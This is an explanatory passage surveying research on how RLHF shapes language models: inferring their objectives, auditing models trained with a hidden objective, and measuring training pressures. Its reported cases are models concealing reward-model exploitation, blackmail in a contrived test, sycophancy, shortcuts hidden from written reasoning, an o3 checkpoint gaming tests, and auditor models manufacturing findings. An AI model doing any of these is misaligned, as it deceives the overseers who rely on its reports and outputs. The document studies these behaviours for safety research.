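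The experiments used four combinations of small language models and tasks, in dialogue and summarisation, and two reinforcement learning algorithms. For each, the researchers set aside 500 prompts and used a separate reward model, with a cut-off chosen by people, to mark the model's answers as satisfactory or not. On new prompts, GPT-4 preferred the ordinary RLHF models to their imitation-trained starting points 67 to 71 percent of the time. After the correction, this rose by 4 to 13 percentage points. On the prompts with unsatisfactory answers, GPT-4 preferred the corrected model to the uncorrected one 73 to 81 percent of the time.

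Liu and colleagues take that last result as evidence that the explanations are faithful. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the corrected models also had an extra round of training aimed at prompts already marked as failures. Reversing an equal number of randomly chosen comparisons and training the policy the same way would show how much of the gain depended on which comparisons were reversed.

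A trait also may not always come from a few training examples. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned only by imitating example responses. It had some traits that other models lacked, including confusion about the date and a willingness to commit blackmail in one highly contrived test. Removing the examples that show such a trait often fails to remove the trait. For date confusion and blackmail, the cause was largely the model that had written the examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed the trait, but dropping the same prompts from the data did not. Perhaps the replacements taught the model to behave differently, while after deletion the remaining examples still passed the trait on. Engels and Nanda do not know which examples carry the trait,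 or what about those examples carries it.

That work studied imitation, and training on comparisons may have different effects. But if a trait can spread through examples that don't visibly contain it, searching for the comparisons most similar to a bad answer will miss some of the causes of that answer.

### Inferring the objective from the answers

Researchers can also apply inverse reinforcement learning to a trained policy instead of a person. For a language model, the DPO formula gives the difference in reward between answers A and B as

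λ × (log [π(A) / π_ref(A)] − log [π(B) / π_ref(B)])

where π is the trained model, π_ref the reference model and λ the penalty for leaving it. If training raised the probability of A from 2 to 8 percent and left B at 5 percent, the trained model acts as if A were worth λ ln 4, or about 1.4λ, more than B. Anyone with both models can calculate this without seeing the reward model.

The formula assumes that the policy is the best one for its objective. If training stopped early, or the policy learned the wrong thing, the formula still returns the reward function for which this policy would have been best. Comparing that function with the real reward model would show where the two differ, which can be useful. But the formula only gives a number for each pair of answers, not a description of what the numbers have in common.

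A cognitive model can supply the words, if its assumptions hold. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed one that psychologists had built to explain polite speech. A speaker has to tell somebody what they thought of that person's cake, which they privately rate from one to five stars. They choose among eight remarks, made up of four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". The chance of remark u when the true rating is s is proportional to

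exp(α × [ω_inf U_inf(u, s) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u)])

This is Boltzmann rationality again, with α in place of β and a reward in three parts. U_inf is high if the listener can work out the true rating from the remark. U_soc is the rating the listener will infer on average, so it is high for flattering remarks. U_pre is high if the remark makes the speaker seem to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness. That balance is φ (unrelated to the φ in the reward model above), which runs from 0 for all kindness to 1 for all honesty. The researchers want to know the three weights ω.

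The speaker's choice of remark depends on the weights. If the cake deserves one star and we ignore U_pre, "terrible" has a U_inf of −0.1 and a U_soc of 1.2, while "not amazing" has −1.2 and 2.5. A speaker who gives information a weight of 0.8 and kindness 0.2 values "terrible" at 0.16 and "not amazing" at −0.46, and will tend to say "terrible". With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the values are 0.68 and 1.02, so "not amazing" becomes the better choice. People trying to be both informative and kind do use such indirect remarks about bad work.

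Murthy and colleagues gave language models these situations as multiple-choice questions, counted the answers, and used Bayes' rule to find the weights that best explained them. They then tracked these weights during preference training in two open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained each model with either DPO or PPO on one of two datasets, UltraFeedback or a set of human comparisons from Anthropic. AI judges had labelled UltraFeedback with an emphasis on truthfulness and following instructions, while the Anthropic comparisons were about helpfulness and harmlessness.

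The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led the models to put more weight on information, and Anthropic's data led them to put more weight on kindness, as expected from what each dataset rewards. But the starting model mattered more than either dataset. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama regardless of the training data, and the two did not converge. If this holds more widely, a developer who reads only the feedback data will misjudge what the finished model values. The choice between DPO and PPO made less difference, but this was not a demanding test because training was brief and the PPO runs used ArmoRM, a reward model trained partly on both datasets.

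Commercial models with a small budget for written reasoning projected more honesty than those with none. φ was 0.23 higher, and a larger budget did not raise it further. For OpenAI and Google, however, the comparison was between different models, so the reasoning may not have caused the increase.

When told to make the listener feel good, the commercial models showed the pattern that Murthy and colleagues had predicted for sycophancy. They put a lot of weight on appearing kind, but little on being informative or on the listener's actual feelings. This description is more specific than "the model flatters people". However, these models were following an instruction to please, and the researchers have not yet tried the method on a model trained to be sycophantic.

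All of these weights depend on the three-part formula being roughly right for language models. The fitted weights predicted held-out answers with an average squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for weights drawn at random. This is a weak test, and a quite different set of motives might pass it too. The formula came from research on people, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may describe a language model better. It is also hard to extend beyond a fixed list of remarks. When they had smaller models write their own alternatives, the remarks did not cover the full range of ratings.

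### Auditing for an objective that somebody planted

Nobody can check an objective inferred for an ordinary model against its true objective. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model a secret objective and asking others to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to give whatever responses it believed reward models would score highly, even where users would not want them. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

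Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the network's weights and training data all found the objective, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find the objective.

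The exercise is good evidence that a determined team with full access can find an objective that a model conceals. It is weaker evidence about which kind of access made the difference, because only the fourth team had restricted access, and it lacked both the weights and the data. The data were also unusually helpful because they contained documents that described the biases outright. An objective that emerged by accident from ordinary feedback would leave no such description.

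Four teams of experts are too few to compare methods, and too expensive to assemble for every model. AuditBench (2026), a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, replaces them with an AI investigator. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that the model does not disclose when asked. In AuditBench, interpretability tools that produced useful evidence when researchers tested them alone often did not help the investigator reach the right answer. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that the benchmark also showed that the auditing systems developers use in practice mostly fail on models with additional training to resist them.

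Rosu and Wang tried to train Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to be a better auditor. It held long conversations with target models and reported what it found. They ran into a familiar problem in designing its reward. When they first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, it learned to press its targets into confessions and produce alarming results. When they rewarded it for identifying a behaviour planted in the target's instructions, it became aggressive and manipulative. Under these two rewards, auditors learned to manufacture findings or to announce conclusions they had not established.

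Comparisons, in which a judge picked the better of two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, worked better. The researchers also made half of the training targets innocent, which they found necessary to keep false alarms rare. If one model in 100 has a hidden objective, an auditor that accuses 5 percent of innocent models will raise about five false alarms for every real case.

| Measure | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model |
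|---|---|---|
| Quality of the audit | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the scenarios | 14.0 | 13.1 |

The trained auditor also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its realism rose from 4.6, although the reward did not single it out. Realism matters because a target may behave well when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

To see what the auditors had learned, Rosu and Wang had a language model summarise the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts and then grouped the summaries. The best auditor had come to rely on controlled experiments, varying the scenario and the framing and treating the target's replies as data, whereas the badly rewarded auditors had pushed for a confession. The best auditor also did well on AuditBench's targets, which are a harder test because their behaviours come from training rather than from instructions they can read.

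An audit of this kind explains a model by naming its objective and showing behaviour that reveals it. Auditors' success at finding planted objectives supports such an explanation of a real model only if real hidden objectives resemble planted ones. A planted objective is a single idea that somebody wrote down, so everyone involved can agree on whether an auditor has found it. A model trained on a few hundred thousand comparisons may instead learn a loose collection of tendencies that no single sentence correctly describes.

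### The model's own account of its reasons

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, developers can read the text to find out why it did something. This could make much of this work unnecessary, but only if the text had a real effect on the answer and mentions everything that mattered. Developers can test the first condition by editing the text and seeing whether the answer changes, but this test can't reveal a reason that the model left out.

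Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

A penalty would do this because training favours whatever earns the most reward. Suppose that a shortcut earns 0.3 more reward than honest work, and that the penalty for writing about it is 0.5. Taking the shortcut openly then earns 0.2 less than honest work, while taking it silently earns 0.3 more, so training favours taking it silently. This can happen even if the model doesn't understand that anyone is reading, as long as it has sometimes taken the shortcut without mentioning it and scored better as a result.

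A developer who relied on the reasoning would have seen the 61 percent fall and concluded that the model was becoming more honest. Google could count the silent shortcuts only because it had evidence of them outside the reasoning. It cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write while reasoning. That policy removes one pressure towards concealment, but the 11.2 percent figure suggests that reasoning can be incomplete even where the pressure is weak.

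Written reasoning can still be useful. One of the o3 checkpoints wrote that it would break a promise because its grader only checked the tests, and investigators can test that explanation by changing what the model believes about the grader. The risk is in assuming that a model behaved well because its reasoning mentions nothing suspicious.

### Which pressures make a trait more common

Google's engineers knew which penalty had caused the change because they found the mistake. Usually, when a trait becomes more common during training, nobody knows why. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a method that describes and quantifies the pressures that change how often a trait appears during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it on several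 training setups and models. Work on the subject has so far relied mostly on verbal arguments, and the researchers want measurements to provide common ground for comparing and testing them. They also want developers to be able to act on the cause of a misaligned trait.

The simplest pressure is the reward itself. The best policy for InstructGPT's objective includes the factor exp(reward/λ), which shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose that 10 percent of a model's responses have some trait, that each earns 0.2 more reward than the rest, and that λ is 0.2. Full training then multiplies the odds of the trait by e, from 1/9 to about 0.30, so its share rises to 23 percent. If λ is 0.1, the share rises to 45 percent. *Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking should emerge, similarly begins by sorting a model's attempts into those with and without the trait.

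Training can make a trait more common even if the grader doesn't reward it. If careful answers are more often correct and also tend to be apologetic, a reward for correctness will make apologies more common. Developers would see the same rise if the grader rewarded apologies directly, but they would then have to correct the grader. When the trait only accompanies what is rewarded, they instead need training cases that separate the two. Langosco and colleagues created such cases by moving the coin in a few of CoinRun's training levels.

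This kind of explanation describes the training process, so it can explain why a trait spreads without showing what in the network produces it or whether it serves any objective. Someone must also have named the trait and be able to recognise it in each response. In Google's run, anyone who had measured shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning would have recorded strong pressure against them.
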